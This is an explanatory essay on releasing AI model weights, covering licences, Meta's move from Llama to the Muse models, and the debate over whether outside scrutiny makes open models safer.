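# Releasing AI model weights: the business case, and the claim that outside scrutiny makes open models safer

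## What it means to release a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the code that runs the model, they are enough to operate it, so a company that publishes them gives anyone with suitable computers a working copy. Several of the largest developers of foundation models (large AI models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks) publish the weights of some or all of their models. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a product such as a chatbot or through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

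Companies that publish weights give a commercial reason and a safety reason for doing so. Commercially, they expect outside developers to build tools and products around a free model, and they expect to profit from this activity. The profit might come from a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another is cheap or plentiful, as chips do when models are free. It might also come from lock-in, where the difficulty of switching keeps users with one supplier or model family when they would otherwise prefer a rival. On safety, the companies argue that outside scrutiny, meaning examination by people the developer neither employs nor directs, finds faults sooner than a closed team could.

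Opponents reply that people who want to remove a model's safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help) can download the weights too, and that nobody can undo a release. Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. One proposed compromise is structured access, in which a developer gives selected outsiders deeper access than the public has but doesn't release the weights.

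### What the numbers do

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In its simplest form, a layer takes an incoming list *x* and computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a further list of weights, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps the stack from reducing to a single multiplication. Real layers are more elaborate, and some of their steps move information between tokens, but most of the computation is multiplication by weights. The intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they differ for every input. After the last layer, the model has a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

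A model's weights begin as random numbers. The training program adjusts them over an enormous amount of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Later rounds of training turn the model into a usable assistant and add safeguards. The developer then saves the weights to files, which contain most of what it paid for in training.

The files are large, but individuals can now use them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for any one token. Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model fits in that memory at one byte per weight, which takes about 816 gigabytes, but not at two bytes, which would take more than 1,600. Storing weights less precisely usually reduces quality a little.

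### What a person can do with a download

Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately. They don't need an account, their prompts stay on their own machines, and the developer can't log or refuse their requests. People without the hardware can buy access from independent companies that host the same files. Meta names Groq, Together AI and several others as hosts for its model. When Amazon (2026) announced an open-weight model named Ergo, it cited customers who wanted this kind of control, whether to run a model on their own machines or to adapt it with their own data.

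Having the weights also lets researchers inspect a model more deeply. They can record the activations at every layer, look for a pattern that appears when the model is about to refuse a request, suppress that pattern mid-run and watch what the model does next. A typical API returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. If outsiders do find faults in open models that they would miss in closed ones, this access is one plausible reason.

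Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and the resulting model is called a derivative. This costs far less than training from scratch because the model has already learned language. A popular shortcut trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where uploaders can tag a new model with the name of its parent. Fine-tuning can teach a model a hospital's vocabulary, but it can also remove the model's safeguards. Meta gave its model additional safety training, reasoning that open weights raise considerations of their own.

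Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. People distill closed models by sending many prompts through an API and saving the answers, but the API's owner charges for each request, can notice the pattern and can close the account. Someone who has the weights can distill the model without per-request fees or monitoring by the owner. They can also train the student model on the full set of probabilities behind every token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

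Finally, the holder can pass the files on. Lambert and Brand exclude re-uploads in formats for home computers from their count of derivatives because these are common enough to inflate it. They also point out that a large deployment may register as one download if the company works from its own copy of the files. A developer therefore has no reliable way to know how many copies of its model are running, or where.

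The download does not include the training code or the checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The Open Source Initiative observes that without these, auditors cannot replicate a model's development, which makes it harder to work out when and where a bias came in.

### Levels of access

Between a chatbot and a full release there are intermediate steps, and each one moves some control from the developer to the outsider.

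| Access | What an outsider can examine | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Product only | Answers as users see them, with the model, its hidden instructions and its filters mixed together | Everything, for all users at once and without notice |
| API | Answers to thousands of chosen prompts under controlled settings, sometimes with token probabilities | The model version, the filters, the price and any user's access |
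| API with fine-tuning | Also how behaviour shifts after training on chosen examples | All of the above, plus which training examples to accept and whether to keep serving the tuned model |
| Weights | Weights, activations, and behaviour with filters off or safeguards trained away | Its own hosted version and its future releases, but no copy already downloaded |
| Weights with data and code | Also what the model learned from and how, with the option of retraining it | The same as for weights alone |

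The most important difference is between the third row and the fourth. In the first three rows, the developer can fix a fault for every user in an afternoon, but the same control lets it replace a model before anyone has repeated an experiment on it. From the fourth row on, an experiment can be repeated for as long as someone keeps the files, but any fault in those files also remains.

Companies often release the weights of some models and not others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as available by API and its gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. It also lists some of Alibaba's Qwen models as available by API and others as open-weight. Meta offered Muse Spark only as a closed model in April 2026 and released the weights of Muse Spark Open that October.

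### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often call any downloadable model "open source". In software the term has a stricter meaning, and the body that maintains its standard definition, the Open Source Initiative (2024), released version 1.0 of a counterpart for AI on 28 October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, an open-source AI system is one that anybody may use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify, and share with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the developer must supply three things:

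- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The last of these has caused the most trouble. A developer has to describe all the training data, explain where it came from and how it was selected, and list where others can get any of it that is public or for sale. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot legally share. The Open Source Initiative's *THE open source ai definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, uses medical AI as its main example, because privacy law may allow a hospital to train on records that it could never publish. On this view, requiring developers to release all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

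Security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the compromise. His post on Schneier on Security, *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that a definition that allows secret training data makes no sense, because that data is the source code of a neural network. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data. This is true, since fine-tuning starts from the weights. But the answer is weaker for people who want to explain a fault or check whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it, because the training data is the evidence they need.

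Even with the concession, few well-known models qualify. The Open Source Initiative reports that when volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they had missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise, not a certification. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that, as of August 2026, none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Complete releases do exist, though they are not the models that set records. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

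Meta's Llama models have drawn the sharpest criticism for being labelled open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the licence for the Llama 3 series fails even the older definition, written for software, because it restricts what people may use the model for, discriminates among users and excludes people in the European Union. It calls marketing such a model as open source "open washing".

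### What a licence can do

A licence is permission with conditions. If a company breaks the conditions, the developer can sue, and that threat works well on firms with assets, lawyers and customers who ask questions. So licence terms shape the lawful market. They can keep a large competitor from building on a model, or reserve some commercial uses for paying customers.

Licence terms don't technically restrict who can use downloaded weights. The weights contain no mechanism to check who is running them, and they give the same answers to licensed and unlicensed users. If the developer deletes its download page or publishes the next version on stricter terms, every existing copy will still work. To enforce the licence, the developer must learn of a breach, identify the person responsible, and find a court with power over that person. It is unlikely to learn of a breach by someone who runs a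 model privately for a criminal purpose.

It is unclear whether copyright covers model parameters. The Open Source Initiative takes no side and expects the courts to clarify the question over time. If copyright does not cover parameters, a developer would have to rely on a contract, and someone who got the files from a third party may never have agreed to one.

### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

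Most large AI developers now release the weights of some of their models. Those that Lambert and Brand track include Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in Europe. Fewer release their strongest models. OpenAI and Google release only smaller ones, and Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed. Moonshot, by contrast, put its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November 2026, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

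Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows daily until the next strong open release, so figures quoted at launch make open models look closer to the frontier than they are for most of the time between releases. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, which was 177 days behind. Meta had claimed that position in October. Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated in May that the gap had averaged four months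 since January 2026.

How open models compare with closed ones varies considerably by task. In Amazon's tests on a software-engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2%. On a benchmark of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7% and Astra 67.9%. Open models lag further behind in cyber skills, which matter most to the argument about misuse, than they do on average. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK government's AI Security Institute had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models.

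The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that pooled 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards questions they can see. The post predates the latest models, but Amazon found something similar on tasks it had kept out of training: Ergo scored 65.4 and beat every other open model in the comparison, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon had reason to make Ergo look good, which makes the 20-point deficit easier to believe. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

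## Meta's reasons for releasing its models, and what it released

Meta built the best-known family of open-weight models but stopped adding to it in 2025. It launched a closed successor in April 2026 and was publishing weights again by August. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, explained the company's policy on releasing weights in two long essays two years apart. The first, from July 2024, gives the fuller business argument, and its claims are specific enough to check against what the company did next.

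### The case Zuckerberg made in 2024

"Open Source AI is the Path Forward" came out on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model until then. In it, Zuckerberg had to explain why a company would spend a fortune on training a model and then give it to everyone, including competitors.

Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing the models came partly from Meta's experience with Apple. Meta reaches most of its users through phones, and Apple decides what iPhone apps may do and takes a cut of many of their sales. Zuckerberg counted building under those constraints among his formative experiences, a complaint Entrepreneur covered in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He did not want Meta to depend in the same way on whichever company ended up owning the best AI model. A firm that depends on a rival's API has to accept the rival's prices,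 and the rival can refuse to support a product that competes with its own.

Meta could have avoided that by training a model and keeping it. Zuckerberg's reason for releasing it was that no ecosystem of outside tools would develop around a model that only Meta used. Making a large model run fast on a particular chip takes specialist work, which a chipmaker will do for a model that thousands of its customers run, but probably not for one that never leaves Meta. The same goes for fine-tuning tools and for programs that serve a model to many users at once. If Llama became the standard, Meta would get much of this work for free, and at Meta's scale a small saving per request adds up to a lot of money.

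In two passages that Gruber (2024) reproduced on his blog, Daring Fireball, Zuckerberg argued that Meta would lose little by releasing its models. He expected AI to be so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best. He also said that Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for companies that do.

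Zuckerberg also had precedents for releasing the models. Linux, a free operating system that companies and volunteers develop together, displaced the proprietary versions of Unix that computer makers sold. Meta had published its server and data-centre designs through the Open Compute Project, suppliers had standardised on them, and Zuckerberg said this saved billions of dollars. Meta had also released PyTorch, a software library that became a standard tool for building neural networks, so outside engineers now improve code that Meta's own researchers use every day.

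Gruber was not sure that Linux was a good analogy. One difficulty is that a bug fix submitted to Linux can become part of the next version, whereas Meta trains each generation of Llama afresh and has no straightforward way to merge in the improvements that others make for particular purposes by fine-tuning. Meta can more easily use outside improvements to the software around the model. PyTorch and the Open Compute Project are closer precedents in this respect, though Meta never made a business of selling either.

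The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) already mentions a less flattering explanation. Doubters thought that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the competition. This is compatible with everything Zuckerberg wrote, but unlike his reasons, it predicts that Meta would stop giving models away if it caught up.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in versions of up to 65 billion weights, and offered it only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, to little effect, and outside developers started building on the model almost at once. The leak thus did a good deal to start the ecosystem that Zuckerberg later gave as the purpose of releasing Llama. One developer,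 Georgi Gerganov, wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Meta lists llama.cpp among the programs that run its October 2026 model.

Meta released its next model, Llama 2, deliberately on 18 July 2023, under terms that let most companies build products on it. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted this with OpenAI, which used to publish its models but had since decided that doing so was "just not wise". Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, with 405 billion weights in its largest version. Zuckerberg called that version the first frontier-level open model. Entrepreneur reported that he also predicted the following year's models would be among the best in the industry.

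Llama 4, in April 2025, fell short of this. Meta released two of its models, Scout and Maverick, which have 109 billion and 400 billion weights according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article puts a third, Behemoth, at nearly 2 trillion. Behemoth, the teacher model for the family, was still only a preview in *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical reference notes from January 2026. In a look back at the Llama family, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a middling reception from users and in independent rankings. Meta's developer site lists no Llama after Llama 4.

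In the summer of 2025 Meta regrouped its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from the data-labelling company Scale AI. At the end of July Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, highlighted the passage that mattered for developers, in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan recalls that Zuckerberg had already expressed some caution on a podcast in 2024, when he said that a significant change in what AI could do might make a release unsafe. But the 2024 essay had presented openness as the route to a safe future, and he was now citing safety as a reason to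 hold some models back.

Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, treated it as a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending, and *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, described it as Meta's first model in a year. People could use Muse Spark in Meta's apps, and a few selected customers got a private preview of an API. The Decoder, a technology news site, linked the switch to a closed model to Meta's enormous spending on data centres and hiring, which had to start paying for itself. Even so, Meta never announced that it was giving up open weights. On launch day Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, and Wang spoke of plans to open later versions.

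Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*, reported on 9 July that the new version would have a paid tier for developers. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the Meta Model API, which launched with this version, was the first paid access Meta had offered to its models. Muse Spark 1.2 and a coding agent, Muse Code, followed in early August.

On 10 August 2026 Meta turned back towards open weights by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights distilled from the larger Muse and meant to run on people's own machines. The same day, Zuckerberg published his second essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026). He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that the new labs were up and running. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that Meta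 had promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Muse Spark Open came out a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October.

Muse Spark 1.2 was not Meta's best model when Meta released its weights. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's PyTorch team, refers to a Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had also launched the more advanced Muse Wonder and kept it closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reported that Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping it closed.

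The August essay is mostly about who should hold power in a world with superintelligence, but it also describes a business strategy quite different from the one in the 2024 essay. Zuckerberg now planned to offer free versions of Meta's AI to billions of people and to set the price of extra computing power by auction. He no longer wrote that Meta's business did not depend on selling models. He now argued for open weights largely on national grounds, saying that he expected open models to make up a large share of the world's AI use and that the United States ought to lead in them. He wanted Washington to leave Chinese open models unrestricted and to loosen the limits on training data that he thought were holding American laboratories back. He also wanted it to protect distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Ars Technica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic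 had been lobbying for help against large-scale distillation.

### What the licences allow

Meta has released these models under three kinds of licence, and the differences follow its business quite closely.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets most users copy, change and redistribute the model for free, and own any derivatives they make. The main exception is for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. They have no rights to the model until Meta grants them, which it may decline to do "in its sole discretion". Because Meta counts users only once, a start-up that later grows past 700 million keeps its rights to the version it already has. In effect, the clause restricts a few companies that were already very large at the time of release. When the clause first appeared, with Llama 2, Fortune (2023) interpreted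 it as a move to lock out rivals and discussed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in that context. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same threshold.

Llama users also have to advertise the model. Anyone who distributes it or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model and distributes the result must begin that model's name with "Llama". Under the Llama 3 licence, as summarised by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, developers could not use Llama's outputs to improve a competing language model. Meta replaced that ban with the naming rule in Llama 3.1, so developers could lawfully distil its largest model. That fits an ecosystem strategy, because a distilled rival with "Llama" in its name helps to make Llama the standard.

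Some of the other clauses are harsher. A user who breaches the agreement can lose the licence and must then delete the model. A user who sues anyone for infringing their intellectual property through Llama or its outputs loses the licence on the day they file, so a publisher that builds on Llama loses the model if it brings a copyright claim over it. Llama 4 also kept the exclusion of the European Union that the Open Source Initiative had criticised in the Llama 3 series. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies the exclusion to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), and TestingCatalog's *Llama 4 brings 10M token context and MoE architecture with 3 new* attributes it to regulatory concerns. Scout and Maverick both accept images, so the exclusion covered every Llama 4 model Meta released.

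Muse Glimmer has none of this. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work if they pass on the licence, keep its notices and mark the files they changed. Baseten, a company that hosts models, also mentions a usage policy. Apache 2.0 is the most permissive licence Meta has given any of its main language models, and Glimmer is a small one. Hugging Face (2026) recommends Glimmer for local use, for privacy or to cut costs. Such uses would have brought an API seller little income anyway.

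Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open with what it calls "limited commercial terms". According to the most detailed account, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), developers pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue over twelve months passes $20 million.

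| | Llama licence | Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Muse Model License (Muse Spark Open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get Meta's permission | Companies with over 700 million monthly users just before the release | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months |
| Credit | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name | Existing notices, and a note of changed files | A "Built with Muse Spark Open" label |
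| Forbidden uses | A long list, including military use, critical infrastructure, spam and fake reviews | None in the licence itself | Military use and critical infrastructure, among any others |

The two thresholds restrict different companies. Under the Llama licence, a hosting firm such as Groq or Together AI could sell access to Llama without paying Meta, while a social network the size of Facebook had to ask permission. At that time Meta competed for people's attention and did not sell access to models. According to Riley, the Muse licence would let a large social network build the model into its own app without a fee, but a mid-sized hosting firm would have to negotiate. Such a firm now competes with the Meta Model API.

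Other developers have written similar terms. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Alibaba set its threshold for one Qwen model at 100 million monthly users. Moonshot asked large users of Kimi K2 only for a credit, but began requiring a separate agreement from some commercial users with Kimi K3.

### How the 2024 reasons have held up

Of Meta's claims, the one about revenue has held up least well. Meta now sells access to its models, which it had said it did not do, and anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open might otherwise have paid for that access. Serving a model also brings in data, which a download does not. Vercel, which resells access to models, offers a "Contributor" tier of Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower price to customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs.

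It is harder to argue that lost sales caused the retreat. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*, reported quarterly revenue of $64.60 billion, and advertising has long supplied nearly all of Meta's income. Even if the API made a remarkable start and brought in a billion dollars a quarter, it would add only about 1.5% to revenue. Meta's costs make the commercial explanation more plausible. Expenses rose 68% in a year, or about 36% without the charge for a legal settlement, while revenue rose 26%, so Meta had reason to look for new income even if the first sums were small. But if income had been its only motive, Meta would have had no reason to publish Muse Spark 1.2 three months after it began charging for access.

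Zuckerberg has come to put more emphasis on the value of a short lead. In 2024 he reasoned that competitors catch up quickly, so releasing a model gives little away. In August 2026 he again wrote that others copy innovations within months, but added that maintaining "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. He was arguing against rules that would delay American releases, not about open weights, but his reasoning also applies to Meta. If a two-month lead is that valuable, a company that publishes its best model on launch day gives up a valuable advantage.

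Both statements can be true if the company waits. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 roughly ten weeks after launching it, when it already had newer models to sell. The delay may not have been planned, but it fits a belief that a lead loses most of its value once competitors catch up. By October, Muse Spark had little lead left to protect. On Meta's own table, as Riley reports it, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, and two other Chinese open models also beat it. It did better at choosing among software tools, where its 89.2 on the MCP-Atlas test was the best score listed. Meta could not have charged much for coding help when developers could download something stronger, so the 2024 argument holds fairly well for this release, but not for a model that is ahead of the free alternatives.

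Waiting undermines the strategy Zuckerberg described in 2024, when he wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by being competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". Meta then went sixteen months without releasing a new open general-purpose language model, from Llama 4 to Muse Glimmer, which had a different name and licence. Developers who had built on Llama expecting a successor had to choose a new model family, and they could choose one from another company.

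The ecosystem argument has held up better than the others. Meta's October release ran on seven widely used serving programs, with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips. Meta's PyTorch team did some of this work. It released chip-level routines that ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as hand-written ones on Nvidia hardware, and showed that the same code worked on AMD hardware, where total throughput rose by 3%. It also added the model to TorchTitan, a training tool, so that outsiders could fine-tune it. To that extent, Meta was building the ecosystem it had expected others to provide. But the team says that Muse Spark Open and the newer Muse Spark 1.3 share the same base model. If so, speed-ups that outside engineers find for the free model should also work on a model that Meta serves itself. Meta can then get much of the benefit Zuckerberg described while releasing only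 the older model.

Meta feared depending on a rival, but avoiding that did not directly require releasing its models. Between April and August 2026, Meta's newest models were all closed, and because it had trained them itself, it depended on nobody else's. Releasing weights protects Meta only indirectly, by keeping in use a standard that no competitor controls, and Chinese developers have been doing that whether or not Meta joins in. An open model also doesn't loosen Apple's control of the iPhone. Meta launched Muse Spark Open with a demonstration on Apple's desktop computers, using Apple's software.

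Zuckerberg's 2024 reasons explain only part of what Meta did. Meta's August essay gave an organisational reason for the pause, saying that releases would resume now that the new labs were running. That is believable for the second half of 2025, when Meta had no new model to release, but less so for April 2026, when it withheld one. The safety concerns in the July 2025 letter could explain the April decision, except that six months afterwards Meta published a later and presumably stronger version, with extra safety training. It also gave its board power over the safety criteria for releases. Observers mostly gave market reasons for the return to open releases. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* cited the rising cost of running AI and demand from businesses that wanted control of their models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new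 open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

Doubters argued in 2024 that Meta released its models' weights because it was behind its competitors, and their theory has held up fairly well. It fits Llama and Meta's return to open releases in August. It fits Muse Spark less well, because that model was weak in coding and Meta still kept it closed in April 2026, perhaps hoping to catch up soon. The theory also fits Muse Wonder, whose weights Meta has not released. Zuckerberg described Wonder to investors in October 2026 as "our first frontier model", although he had used nearly the same words for Llama 3.1 405B two years before. If the newer description is right, Meta has never released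 the weights of a frontier model.

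## The argument that outside scrutiny makes models safer

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued for releasing weights on both commercial and safety grounds. He wrote that open models should be safer than closed ones because they are more transparent and "can be widely scrutinized", and he pointed to open-source software, which he thought had been more secure for the same reason. Other defenders of open weights make much the same argument and cite the same precedent.

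### What supporters of open models claim

In 2023, researchers, campaigners and executives signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which now has 1,821 signatures. They held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same of proprietary technology. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, as well as people with no model to promote, such as Bruce Schneier and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how to manage and release open-source AI, so the statement supports openness in general more than any particular release.

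Companies made this argument on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Meta, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting open models. He noted that OpenAI signed late and that Anthropic did not sign but published its own position three days afterwards.

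The signatories wrote that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that each one becomes a single point of failure for a country that relies on only a few. They argued that open weights let many researchers examine how a model behaves, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought a ban would be the wrong response, because defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use.

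Many of the signatories profit from open models, since chipmakers and hosting companies sell the computing power that the models run on. They also include security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose expertise is more relevant here. But the signatories cited no studies of AI models, and their main evidence on safety was the history of open-source software.

A stronger version of the argument is that outsiders can find problems the developer's own testers miss. Internal testers work to a launch date, share tools and assumptions, and report to managers who don't want delays, so they tend to miss the same things. Outsiders bring other languages, professions and motives, and some of them want to embarrass the developer. The developer can't cut off their access if it dislikes their results, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment on the same weights. Even the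 prospect of scrutiny may help, because a company that expects outsiders to examine its model has a reason to test it properly first.

### Scrutiny and the balance of power

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was mainly making a different argument. In an essay Meta published that month, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and mentions scrutiny in only two passages. In one, he writes that open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and upgrade to the latest version. In the other, he writes that once billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal AI agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But people can scrutinise an agent in that sense just by using it, whether or not its weights are public.

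Part of the balance-of-power argument was already in the 2024 essay. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* quotes a line from that essay about larger actors checking "the power of smaller bad actors". The later change in emphasis matters because the scrutiny and balance-of-power arguments need different evidence. The scrutiny argument is that a model ends up with fewer faults because many people examine it. The balance-of-power argument is about who has capable AI, and it could hold even if nobody examined a model. Zuckerberg's example is a superintelligent lawyer, which would create an unfair advantage in court if only one person had it but would make justice fairer if everybody did. A company could supply that lawyer to everyone through a closed app. It could also let outsiders examine a model in depth without letting the public use it.

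According to Nolan, Zuckerberg warned in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. This fits badly with the scrutiny argument, because if scrutiny made every model safer on balance, the most capable models would gain the most from release. His warning implies that he expects the harms of release to exceed the benefits above some level of capability, so he too treats scrutiny as one consideration among several.

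### The steps the argument depends on

For outside scrutiny to make an open model safer than it would have been if closed, six things have to go right:

1. Outsiders get the access they need. Weights are enough for many tests, but tracing a fault to its origin may take the training data.
2. Enough skilled people look. Permission to examine a model doesn't give anyone the time, hardware or pay to do it.
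3. They find faults that the developer's staff would have missed, or find them sooner.
4. They report what they find. Someone who discovers a fault can also sell it, exploit it or keep quiet.
5. Somebody fixes the fault, and the fix reaches the people who use the model.
6. The gain is larger than whatever attackers learn from the same access.

Losses at each step compound. If four faults in five made it through each of the first five steps, only about a third would end up fixed. The argument could still hold, because closed developers also overlook faults and leave others unfixed, and what matters is how the two compare. But evidence for one step doesn't establish the conclusion, so showing that outsiders found a hundred faults in an open model doesn't show that the model became safer.

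Evidence about open-source software goes back decades, compared with only a few years for AI models, so researchers can use it to see which of these steps tend to fail.

### "Given enough eyeballs"

The best-known statement of the idea is Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). Raymond, a programmer, wanted to explain why Linux worked so well even though volunteers scattered across the internet were writing it. Most developers believed that a small team should test a large program for months and release it rarely, much as craftsmen build a cathedral. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, let anyone read the code and sometimes released more than one version in a day. Raymond summed up the lesson as Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone will see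 how to fix it.

Raymond described how this works in a later revision of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. A subtle bug can cause several symptoms, and several routes may lead from a symptom back to the error. A programmer working alone tries the routes one after another and may well start with a hard one. If fifty people try at once, somebody will probably start with an easy one. Access to the source code also improves bug reports, because a user who can see the code may name the faulty line instead of reporting only that the program crashed.

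Large groups usually spend more time coordinating. A team of *N* people who all talk to one another has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the communication. Raymond thought open projects avoided this because testers mostly work separately and report to a small core team. Torvalds added the correction that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and he considered finding it the harder part.

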